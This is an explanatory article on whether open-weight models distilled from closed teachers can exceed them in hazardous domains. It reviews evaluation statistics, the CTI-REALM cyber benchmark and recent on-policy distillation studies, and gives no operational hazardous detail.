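# Whether a distilled open model can exceed its closed teacher in a hazardous domain

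## What does it mean for a distilled model to exceed its teacher?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is often a closed model, which the public can use only through its developer's service. The student may be an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, run and train further. This arrangement matters most in hazardous domains, such as offensive cybersecurity or work with pathogens, where skill could enable severe harm. The question is whether the student can become more capable than its teacher in these domains.

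Whether a student can exceed its teacher matters for assessing AI risk. Developers test their strongest closed models for dangerous skills. If a student cannot exceed its teacher, the teacher's results also give an upper bound for every open model distilled from it. For example, a teacher that cannot complete a simulated network intrusion will not produce a student that can. If a student can exceed its teacher, assessors have to test the student itself and allow for training that other people may add later, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

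Developers and legislators have both judged one model by reference to another. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) defends the release of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss partly on the ground that even a deliberately dangerous version scored below the closed model o3. In New York, the original text of the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, covered certain distilled models as well as the large models behind them. The law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes the law's definition of distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Rough equality with the teacher was thus part of the legal definition, which left it unclear whether the law covered a much weaker or much stronger student. The legislature later removed the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New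 York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

### How distillation works and how testers keep score

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher a large set of problems, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. The developer can target a particular skill by choosing the problems, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

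Distillation can greatly improve a weak student. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, at first solved 0.76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. After training on worked solutions from three commercial models, it solved between 51.75% and 54.78%, depending on the teacher. Training on the questions and final answers alone brought it only to 3.43%, so nearly all of the gain came from the teachers' intermediate steps. How much those steps help evidently depends on the task. On MATH, a harder set, the student rose from 1.01% to between 12.09% and 16.33% with worked solutions, but training on questions and answers alone brought it to 11.25%.

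Distillation is routine in the industry. CNAS lists several authorised uses: OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. Other developers distil without permission. Toner cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated from early evidence that newer countermeasures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

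Testers usually compare a student with its teacher by pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks on its first try and 65 within ten tries, its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@10 is 65%. The two scores can differ widely because a model that solves a task one time in five has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. As k grows, pass@k approaches the model's coverage, the share of tasks it can solve at all.

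Pass@k is useful to an attacker only if a verifier can pick out the attempt that worked. A verifier is a program, experiment or judge that decides whether an answer is correct. In a capture-the-flag contest, a common cybersecurity exercise, a program can check in a moment whether the contestant has found a hidden string of text. In biology, the verifier may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, or an expert who can only estimate whether a plan would succeed. Software can also be hard to verify. According to CNAS, any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a whole codebase still works after translation into another programming language.

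Verifiers also matter in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. If a reliable verifier exists, the scores can come from it instead of the teacher. The student can then get information about which answers are right beyond what its teacher supplied, which is the main reason to doubt that the teacher's level is a fixed limit.

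### Four findings that share one description

"The student beat its teacher" can describe four different findings, and each of them answers a different question about risk.

The most demanding meaning is a win in a matched comparison, a test in which student and teacher get the same tools, time, attempts and freedom from refusals. Closed models usually decline hazardous requests, so the teacher has to be tested as a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse and that developers use to measure full ability. The two models also need equivalent scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns). Only a win under these conditions shows that the student has more skill than the teacher, and therefore that tests of the teacher no longer set an upper limit on the student's ability.

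A student may also outscore its teacher because it was given more attempts or more help during testing. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of tasks in one attempt, while the student solves 45% in one attempt and 70% in ten. The student's 70% is real, and it matters for judging what a determined person with computing power could do with the open model. It does not show that the student is more skilled, because ten attempts would have raised the teacher's score too. Information supplied during a test can have a similar effect. *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft study (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), found that giving GPT-5-Mini stored notes in a cybersecurity test closed 33% of its gap to the larger GPT-5. An assessor who sees a student outscore its teacher should therefore ask how hard the closed model's testers tried to get its best performance. If they gave it one attempt and few tools,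 its published score is not a good measure of what it could do.

A student can outscore a more capable teacher if the teacher refuses tasks it could solve. Suppose a closed model can solve 60 of 100 hazardous tasks but refuses 45 of those 60, so it scores 15. A student that can solve only 30 but refuses none scores 30. The comparison is still informative because it shows what the open model adds to the help a malicious user can already get from the public service. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes how distillation can transfer core capabilities without the accompanying safety measures. A student can therefore increase risk even when it is much less capable than its teacher.

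Finally, a student may beat a closed model that had no part in training it. For example, a student of one company's best model may outscore another company's cheaper or older one. Such comparisons help show how far open models are from the frontier, and whether a dangerous skill is still confined to services that can monitor their users. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model on the group's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Such an open model will outscore many older closed ones. That doesn't show whether it has exceeded its own teacher, and for many open models the public does not know which models were the teachers.

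### How much of the teacher's lead the student recovers

Most students end up somewhere between their starting point and their teacher, so a simple win or loss wastes information. A more useful measure is the gap recovered, the student's gain from training divided by the teacher's original lead over it. Write W for the student's score before training, F for its score afterwards and S for the teacher's score:

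gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

If a student model scores 30 before training and 54 afterwards, and its teacher scores 60, the student has gained 24 of the 30 points that separated them, or 80% of the gap. A score of 60 would bring the figure to 100%, and a score of 66 would bring it to 120%, meaning the student had exceeded its teacher. The figure is negative when a student does worse after distillation than before. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) records tasks on which this happened to at least one student. The paper labels each teacher's score the "Teacher Ceiling", but this is a convention for reading the results, since the arithmetic allows a student to score higher.

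Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the ratio in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to study a different problem, whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, then trained a second copy on correct answers and used that copy's score as the ceiling. A ratio of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. GPT-4, supervised by a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an improved training method.

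The same score means different things in the two kinds of study. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor's performance is the bottom of the scale, so a student at 50% has already beaten it. In distillation from a stronger closed model, the teacher's performance is the top of the scale, and a student at 50% is only halfway there. The 2023 result shows that a student can outperform the model whose answers it learned from, but that student was much more capable than its supervisor before training began. An open-weight student of a frontier model usually lacks that advantage.

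The formula becomes unreliable when S is close to W, because it then divides by a small number. If a student starts at 30 and ends at 33, and its teacher scores 32, the gap recovered is 150%. If the teacher scores 31 instead, the figure doubles to 300%. If the teacher scores 29, it becomes −300%, even though the student has improved by the same amount and leads its teacher by more. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) contains a real case. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the weak supervisor scored 89.4% and the supposed ceiling 89.1%, which left no gap to recover, and the paper treats the ratio as invalid there. On GSM8K the same pair scored 11.6% and 12.6%, so a half-point change in the student's score would move the ratio by 50 percentage points. Reports should always give the three scores alongside the percentage.

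Another difficulty is that outsiders rarely know W for the best-known open models. CNAS notes that isolating the contribution of distillation would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs. The developer holds the untrained baseline and the training data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outside analysts can compare such a model with a closed one, but they cannot work out what share of a gap distillation closed.

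### How far chance can move a comparison

A test contains a limited number of tasks, and another selection of equally good tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The student in the example above scored 54%. On a test of 100 tasks its standard error is about 5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, which runs from roughly 44% to 64% and so includes the teacher's 60%. On 1,000 tasks the interval would shrink to about 51% to 57%, and the teacher would clearly be ahead.

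The standard error of the difference between two percentages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is about 7 points, so the teacher's 6-point lead has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 20 points. A student that has "recovered 80% of the gap" on 100 tasks may actually have passed its teacher or may be far behind.

A paired comparison gets more information from the same test. Both models attempt the same tasks, and the analyst counts the tasks that only the student solved and the tasks that only the teacher solved, ignoring those that both solved or both failed. The same overall scores can come from very different counts. If the student scores 54 out of 100 and the teacher scores 60, the teacher might have solved everything the student solved and six more tasks. If the two models were equally good, all six disagreements would favor the same model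 only about 3% of the time. Alternatively, the student might have solved 20 tasks that the teacher failed, and failed 26 that the teacher solved. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time.

Pairing helps more when the two models tend to fail the same tasks. Miller expects the scores of most pairs of language models to move together, so pairing would add precision without further testing. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated the benefit for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks. If two models each solve about half of the tasks, their overall percentages must differ by 11 points to meet the conventional standard of significance. Pairing reduces that to 8 points. Pairing combined with running each model many times on each task and averaging the results reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

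Averaging over repeated runs helps because a model's answer to the same question varies from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026) warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Averaging does not correct for the choice of tasks, however. If a student beats its teacher in ten runs on the same 40 tasks, this shows only that it is better at those tasks.

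Related tasks are another problem, because ten questions about one network provide less information than ten questions about ten networks. When Miller accounted for such groups in DROP, a reading test, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. Published standard errors are often too small for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found typical reported figures 40 to 60% too low. These problems matter a great deal in hazardous domains, where tests are expensive to build and often have fewer than 100 tasks. Some researchers accept small tests if the tasks are too hard to solve by luck, and Wang grants that a single solution to a famous open problem would be convincing. But once models solve some of the tasks some of the time, the ordinary rules about sample size apply.

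### A turn limit that changed a ranking

Careful statistics cannot correct for test rules that favour one side. A clear example comes from CTI-REALM, the Microsoft benchmark on which GPT-5-Mini received its notes. It tests defensive work. An agent (a model that acts through tools over many turns) reads a report about a cyberattack, searches computer logs for traces of the attack and writes a rule to detect it. Each stage counts towards a score between 0 and 1, with 65% of the weight on the final detection. Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations of closed models on 50 tasks, with at most 70 messages per task. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.637, and the standard errors ranged from about 0.02 to 0.04.

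In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran the same 50 tasks on 19 open-weight and 7 closed models and examined the message limit. An agent that runs out of messages never submits an answer, and the benchmark gives it zero for every stage, even those it completed, so a slow but competent model can lose many points. At the published limit of 70 messages, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 ranked first with 0.69. It led the best closed model, GPT-5.6-sol, by 0.010 (95% interval −0.042 to 0.055), so the result does not establish which of the two is better.

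Garg and colleagues then raised the limit to 300 messages, at which no model ran out. The order at the top changed:

| Model | Weights | Score with up to 300 messages | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi-K3 | open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok-4.6 | closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | closed | 0.68 | $9 |

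GLM-5.3-flash gained more than any other model. DeepSeek-v4-flash, also open-weight, gained the second most. It had run out of messages on 12 of its 50 tasks, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 once it could finish. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-5.6-sol, could not benefit from the 300-message limit because they had already completed every task under a lower one. An assessor who saw only the 70-message results would have underrated GLM-5.3-flash by more than 0.1, and a patient attacker could avoid the message limit by letting the program run longer.

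The new ranking is fragile. In a paired analysis, GLM-5.3-flash led Kimi-K3 by 0.025, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.057. But GLM-5.3-flash's score of 0.74 comes from a run limited to 150 messages, in which Garg and colleagues repeated the two unfinished tasks with a limit of 300. When they reran all 50 tasks with the 300-message limit, the model scored 0.703 and would have placed third, behind Kimi-K3 and Grok-4.6. Repeating only the unfinished tasks also gave the model a second attempt at them, though two tasks out of 50 can change the average by at most 0.04. Garg and colleagues therefore claim parity between the best open-weight and closed models and do not rank them. Parity is still a better result for open models than the lag of six to seven months that Barry reported, which suggests that how far open models trail the frontier depends considerably on the task.

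CTI-REALM is indirect evidence on whether students can exceed their teachers, because Garg and colleagues compared open models with closed ones in general and did not match any student with its teacher. Their results also depend on the scoring method. The benchmark grades a detection query by the rows of data that the agent copies into its answer, without running the query. On that measure, the median closed model led the median open-weight model by 0.50 to 0.43. When Garg and colleagues ran the queries on the 36 tasks that allowed it and checked which attack events they caught, the closed models' lead widened to 0.71 against 0.57. The best model of each kind still scored about the same, with Grok-4.6 at 0.78 and the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro at 0.75.

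## Does imitation hold a student at its teacher's level?

A student that learns only by copying its teacher can, at best, equal it. The reason lies in the quantity that distillation minimises. For a given prompt, the teacher produces each possible output y with some probability p(y), and the student produces it with probability q(y). Training reduces the cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

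The sum, taken over all possible outputs, is large when the student gives low probability to outputs the teacher often produces. For a fixed teacher, it is lowest when q(y) equals p(y) for every output, so a student that imitates perfectly copies the teacher's errors along with its successes.

Suppose a teacher answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 30%. Measured against the teacher's answers, a student with the same percentages has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while a student that answers correctly 90% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.76. The second student is more accurate but imitates the teacher less closely, so further training would pull it back towards 70%.

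Adding more teachers doesn't remove the cap by itself. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that when several experts each label a random share of the data, an ideal imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour, which cannot score higher than the best expert. The proof already assumes that the student has unlimited data and capacity, so more of either would not help.

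The argument applies to a student that sees all of its teacher's outputs, answers with the same randomness as the teacher and has no other source of ability. Real students often break at least one of these conditions. A trained network is never a perfect copy of its teacher, and the differences can be improvements. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello et al., 2018), students with the same design and size as their teachers outperformed them at classifying images and predicting text.

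### Why most students fall short

A small student may lack the capacity to represent everything its teacher does. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured this with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, using a teacher with 8 billion parameters and students with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion. Across three mathematics tests, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's pass@1. When all the models reasoned at length before answering, which helps the teacher a great deal, the figures fell to 76%, 46% and 34%.

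Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a teacher gets each step right 99.5% of the time and a student 99%, they complete a ten-step task about 95% and 90% of the time. On a 100-step task, the figures are 61% and 37%. This assumes the steps are independent, but one mistake often makes the next more likely. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the cause, exposure bias. The student learns from text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, so after an error it may face a situation that was not in its training examples. A network intrusion takes many dependent steps, so a student's score on short security questions may overstate its ability to carry one out.

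For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters at first judged the imitators about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks the training data covered well.

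Later work has shown that imitation can transfer narrow skills much better when the teacher's outputs include its reasoning, as in the small Llama model that went from under 1% to over 50% on school mathematics. But a student can perform worse with a teacher that is too far ahead of it than with a weaker one. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) by fitting formulas that predict a student's performance from its size, its training data and its teacher's quality.

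### Training only on answers that pass a check

The most direct way for a student to exceed its teacher's level is filtered distillation, in which a verifier rejects the teacher's wrong outputs before the student sees them. The student then imitates the teacher's successful outputs. CyberForge has applied this method to cybersecurity.

An example with ten tasks shows how far this could raise the ceiling. Suppose the teacher solves four of them with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.3, and never solves the other three.

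| Number of tasks | Teacher's success rate per attempt | Ideal student's success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all ten | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The teacher's pass@1 is 0.45. Every accepted output for the first seven tasks is correct, so a student that imitates those outputs perfectly solves all seven at the first attempt. The teacher's coverage, rather than its pass@1, therefore limits the student.

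The student reaches 0.70 only if several conditions hold. The verifier must make no mistakes, and the student must have enough capacity. The teacher must also make enough attempts. If it makes four attempts at a task it solves 30% of the time, there is a 24% chance that none succeeds and the student gets no example. Even with more attempts, most of the student's examples come from easy tasks. Ten attempts at each task would produce about 36 accepted outputs from the four easy tasks and only nine from the three harder ones. Finally, the student must learn a method that works on new problems, not just memorise seven solutions.

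Filtering yields no examples for the three tasks that the teacher never solves. The training pipeline in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), for instance, drops a problem if the teacher cannot solve it. The student's lead also depends on how many attempts each model gets, because with a verifier and enough attempts the teacher would solve the same seven tasks. The student therefore leads at pass@1, but its lead disappears at pass@k for large k. The lead would matter most to someone who cannot risk a failed attempt.

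Experiments give conflicting results on how much to filter a teacher's solutions for correctness. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, a student averaged 50.8% on five reasoning tests after training on only its teacher's correct solutions, and 45.6% after training on all of them. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that students did worse when the researchers removed incorrect answers from the 16 they had sampled from each teacher. A wrong solution may contain many sound steps, and discarding wrong solutions leaves less training data, with a larger share of easy problems.

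*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether students improve when they also train on the sound steps of failed runs. Students trained only on successful runs solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. Adding the sound steps of failed runs raised this to 32.2%. A critic model that can make mistakes chose those steps, so the method depends on judging individual steps, which is more demanding than testing the final program.

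Strict filtering can also raise pass@1 while reducing coverage. *Pair-In, Pair-Out* (2026) kept only the questions that the teacher solved in at least a set share of four attempts. Raising this threshold steadily increased the student's average accuracy, but its pass@4 peaked at a threshold of 50% and then fell, because stricter filters removed the hardest questions. An attacker with a good verifier and time to retry might therefore prefer a student with higher pass@4, even if its pass@1 is lower.

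### Averaging away scattered mistakes

A student can also improve on its teachers by answering less randomly than they do. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model answers. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses outputs in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always chooses the most probable one. In the earlier example of a model that is right 70% of the time, lowering the temperature towards 0 would make it right nearly every time, without further training.

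Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in chess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters on game records from the website Lichess, using only players below a chosen rating. The models learned to predict the next character of each record and received no ratings or rewards. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to 0, both played at about 1500. At higher temperatures, they did not surpass the players they had learned from.

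The effect works like a vote, because weak players blunder in different ways, so each blunder is rare while the sound move is fairly common. A low temperature then selects the sound move. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves matching the chess engine Stockfish's top choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, and most of that gain came from a few important positions.

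This works only if the teachers make different mistakes. When most of them make the same mistake, a model sampled at low temperature makes it consistently. A third chess model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training data, where the moves varied less than in the other two sets. They also stress that removing errors is different from finding a solution that no expert could have devised.

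The chess result is weaker evidence than it first seems that a student can exceed a single closed model. Human players have no temperature setting, but the developer of a closed model can lower its temperature or take a vote among its answers. A student that only removes the teacher's random errors would therefore have no advantage in a matched comparison, and it would still share the teacher's consistent mistakes.

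A student can gain more from several teachers with different strengths than from one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low-temperature imitator can outperform every expert it learns from if each expert is reliable on a different part of the problem and guesses at random elsewhere. *Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) proposes a related method for language models, which ignores unreliable teachers on each problem and gives more weight to those with better scores. If one company's model is good at finding software flaws and another's at planning long tasks, a student of both might exceed either. A risk assessment that assumed the student could not exceed its strongest teacher would then underestimate it.

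### Ability the student already had

Imitation can bring out knowledge that a student had before it was trained on its teacher's outputs. This explains the weak-to-strong generalisation that Burns and colleagues found when GPT-4 outperformed the GPT-2-level model that supervised it. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about language, so even flawed labels could indicate which task to perform. A student can often learn that task more easily than it can learn the supervisor's particular mistakes. The study's improved training method reinforced the strong model's confident predictions when they conflicted with the weak labels.

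*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* extends this to long worked solutions. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had 7 billion parameters and averaged 30.7% on the five reasoning tests before training. Its teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters but had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and it averaged 30.9%. Training on the teacher's correct solutions raised the student's average to 50.8%, compared with 49.3% for a copy of the student trained directly with reinforcement learning. The student far surpassed its teacher, apparently because the teacher demonstrated a way of reasoning and the student had more knowledge to apply to it.

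The study reports that the student's lead over its teacher is, on average, 141% of the lead held by the copy trained with reinforcement learning. A science test with a gap of only 2.5 points inflates that average, and the figure calculated from the overall scores is about 108%.

The same could happen with an open-weight model that has read widely in biology or computer security but rarely applies what it knows to long problems. A teacher's worked solutions might train it to use that knowledge, even if the teacher knows less than it does about some parts of the subject. Tests of the teacher would then be a poor guide to how capable the student could become. The best early warning would come from testing the open model before distillation, with a thorough effort to elicit its abilities.

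### Learning from the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation reduces the problem of accumulated errors by having the student write the answers. The teacher then scores every token, meaning each word or piece of a word. In the common version, the score is

score = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. The student gets feedback on situations its own mistakes led to, which a fixed set of teacher solutions cannot provide.

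Imitation trains a student to match its teacher. *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, even if training weights some tokens more than others. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes on-policy distillation alone as bounded by its teacher. Students that have exceeded their teachers usually learned from additional information.

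One method, called ExOPD, extrapolates beyond the teacher. It compares the teacher with a reference model, such as the student before training, and pushes the student further in the direction that separates them. If r(y) is the reference model's probability for an output, the ideal student has probabilities proportional to

r(y) × (p(y) / r(y))^λ

When λ is 1, the ideal student matches the teacher. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and the teacher 60%, and both give the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The ideal student is then correct about 65% of the time with λ at 1.25, and about 77% with λ at 2. The formula also makes any mistake more frequent if the teacher makes it more often than the reference model does.

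Chen and colleagues used this method to let a model teach itself. Their models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. They switched on more experts, trained this larger version with reinforcement learning and then distilled it back into the original configuration. The resulting models often surpassed their temporary teachers and scored up to 22.2 points higher than the original models in a subject area. Because student and teacher began with identical parameters, the results offer little evidence about learning from an unrelated closed model.

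### Students that passed their teachers in 2026

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain over a larger teacher. The teacher's and student's log-probabilities differed 3.5 times as much for words of style and formatting as for mathematical content, so much of the training in ordinary on-policy distillation goes towards copying the teacher's style. The paper's method, SD-OPD, sets the size of each update by how far the student has already moved from its pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to determine whether the update is in the right direction.

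Wang and colleagues' method, Dr. OPD, uses a verifier to separate helpful corrections from unhelpful ones. It estimates whether following the teacher on a given token would raise the student's rate of correct answers, and weights the correction accordingly. This makes the method partly reinforcement learning.

The table gives average scores in percent. SD-OPD used six mathematics tests. Dr. OPD used five mathematics tests and three programming tests, so its scores are not comparable with the others.

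| Student | Teacher | Subject | Before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | New method | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B | mathematics | 37.0 | 65.7 | 76.1 (SD-OPD) | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | mathematics | 36.1 | 62.8 | 70.6 (SD-OPD) | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | mathematics | 25.0 | 43.2 | 53.1 (SD-OPD) | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 22.6 | 25.3 | 35.0 (Dr. OPD) | 34.1 |
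| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 41.4 | 43.4 | 48.4 (Dr. OPD) | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | mathematics | 34.1 | 55.6 | 57.8 (Dr. OPD) | 55.2 |

With SD-OPD, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 76.11% against its teacher's 73.82%, recovering 106% of the initial gap between them. Ordinary on-policy distillation recovered 78%. The teacher has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so its size advantage is smaller than the total suggests. In the four other pairings that Fang and colleagues tested, the student remained below its teacher on average.

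The size of the lead also depends on how one combines the tests. The average gives equal weight to six tests, four of which contain only 30 problems each. The student won on three of those four and on a test of 40 problems. On MATH500, the largest test, it scored 93.7% to the teacher's 95.7%. If all 660 problems counted equally, the teacher would lead by about 89.8% to 89.0%. MATH500 is too easy to distinguish strong models well, so this reweighting doesn't overturn the result, but rough equality is a safer conclusion than a clear win.

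The smaller Dr. OPD student's lead over its teacher is more fragile. Wang and colleagues tested five positive settings for how strongly the verifier influences the weights, and only one took the student above its teacher's 34.1%. They also tested the student every ten training steps on the same problems used for the final comparison and reported its best result, an advantage the teacher didn't have. In programming, the same student closed only 62% of the gap to its teacher.

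The teacher was also far from its potential. Qwen3-4B scored 34.1% as a teacher, but a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 55.2% on the same tests. A student can therefore surpass such a teacher without approaching the limit for a model of that size.

### How much came from the teacher?

Some of the gains credited to distillation don't require a teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by making its own least likely tokens even less likely, without a teacher, correct answers or rewards. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 13.4% to 48.9%. On-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised it to only 32.1%.

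The student's starting point partly explains this result. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a "thinking mode", which the researchers had switched off. The untrained student scored 46.6% with it on. The training therefore seems to have restored a way of reasoning the student already had, and its answers did become longer and more reflective. Fang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also switched thinking mode off, so their students' low starting scores may hide similar abilities. The teacher still mattered in at least one of these methods, SD-OPD. When Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's guidance, a 1.7-billion-parameter student began giving answers of a few tokens and scored zero on every test.

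*Solving Without Stopping* gives the strongest evidence that distillation mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It used ordinary on-policy distillation without a verifier and sampled each model 32 or 48 times per problem. In all 27 combinations of student size, training method and test, the distilled student's pass@1 stayed below the share of problems the student could solve at least once before training. Problems the student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of its improvement.

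Coverage, the share of problems a student solves at least once, usually changed by about ten percentage points or less. The main exception was the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode, whose coverage on the hardest test rose from 40% to 70%, or from 12 problems to 21. Distillation can therefore extend what a student can solve, although it did so clearly in few cases.

The smaller students also became less able to end their answers. In thinking mode, many kept writing until they hit the length limit, even though the correct number had often appeared early in their reasoning. This happened because the teacher gave almost no signal to stop once an answer ran on. Part of these students' shortfall was therefore a failure to settle on an answer, which better software around the model might fix.

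A student can also exceed its earlier coverage. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Ding and Zhang's experiment solved 40% of the AIME24 problems at least once in 32 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 48.9% in a single attempt on average. However, the untrained model had solved 80% at least once in thinking mode, so the 40% measured without thinking mode greatly understated its ability. To estimate what distillation could achieve, an assessor has to measure coverage using the model's best settings as well as many attempts.

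### Why the strongest teacher can teach worst

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers for the same student, the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, hardly improved the student, whose accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition stayed near 2%. The best final student came from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that was also trained with reinforcement learning.

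The researchers traced the failure to the teacher's scores. They calculated the average score per token for the student's correct answers and subtracted the average for its incorrect ones. A useful teacher should produce a positive difference. For the strongest teacher the difference was persistently negative, so its scores steered the student towards wrong answers. A strong model may give a low probability to a weak student's correct solution simply because it would have written the solution differently. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a teacher's feedback can become less useful when the student's text is very unlike the teacher's own.

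Ding and Zhang found a similar decline in quality as teachers grew. A 4-billion-parameter teacher's scores for the final answer disagreed with the answer's correctness 31% of the time. For a 235-billion-parameter teacher, the figure was 51%, mostly because it marked down nearly every answer, right or wrong. Yet students of the 4-billion-parameter teacher improved about equally whether the researchers kept or removed the misleading examples, which is hard to reconcile with the view that accurate scores determine success. But the two studies measured accuracy differently, and Ding and Zhang started with an extensively trained student, which may have made it less dependent on its teacher.

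In experiments by Fang and colleagues, a stronger teacher did not reliably produce a better student. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scored 73.8% and a 4-billion-parameter one scored 62.0%, but their 1.7-billion-parameter students scored only half a point apart. MiMo-7B, a teacher from another family, scored 70.2% and produced a better student than either Qwen3 teacher. With MiMo-7B as the teacher, ExOPD scored 44.4% and ordinary distillation scored 50.7%, although ExOPD had the higher score with both Qwen3 teachers.

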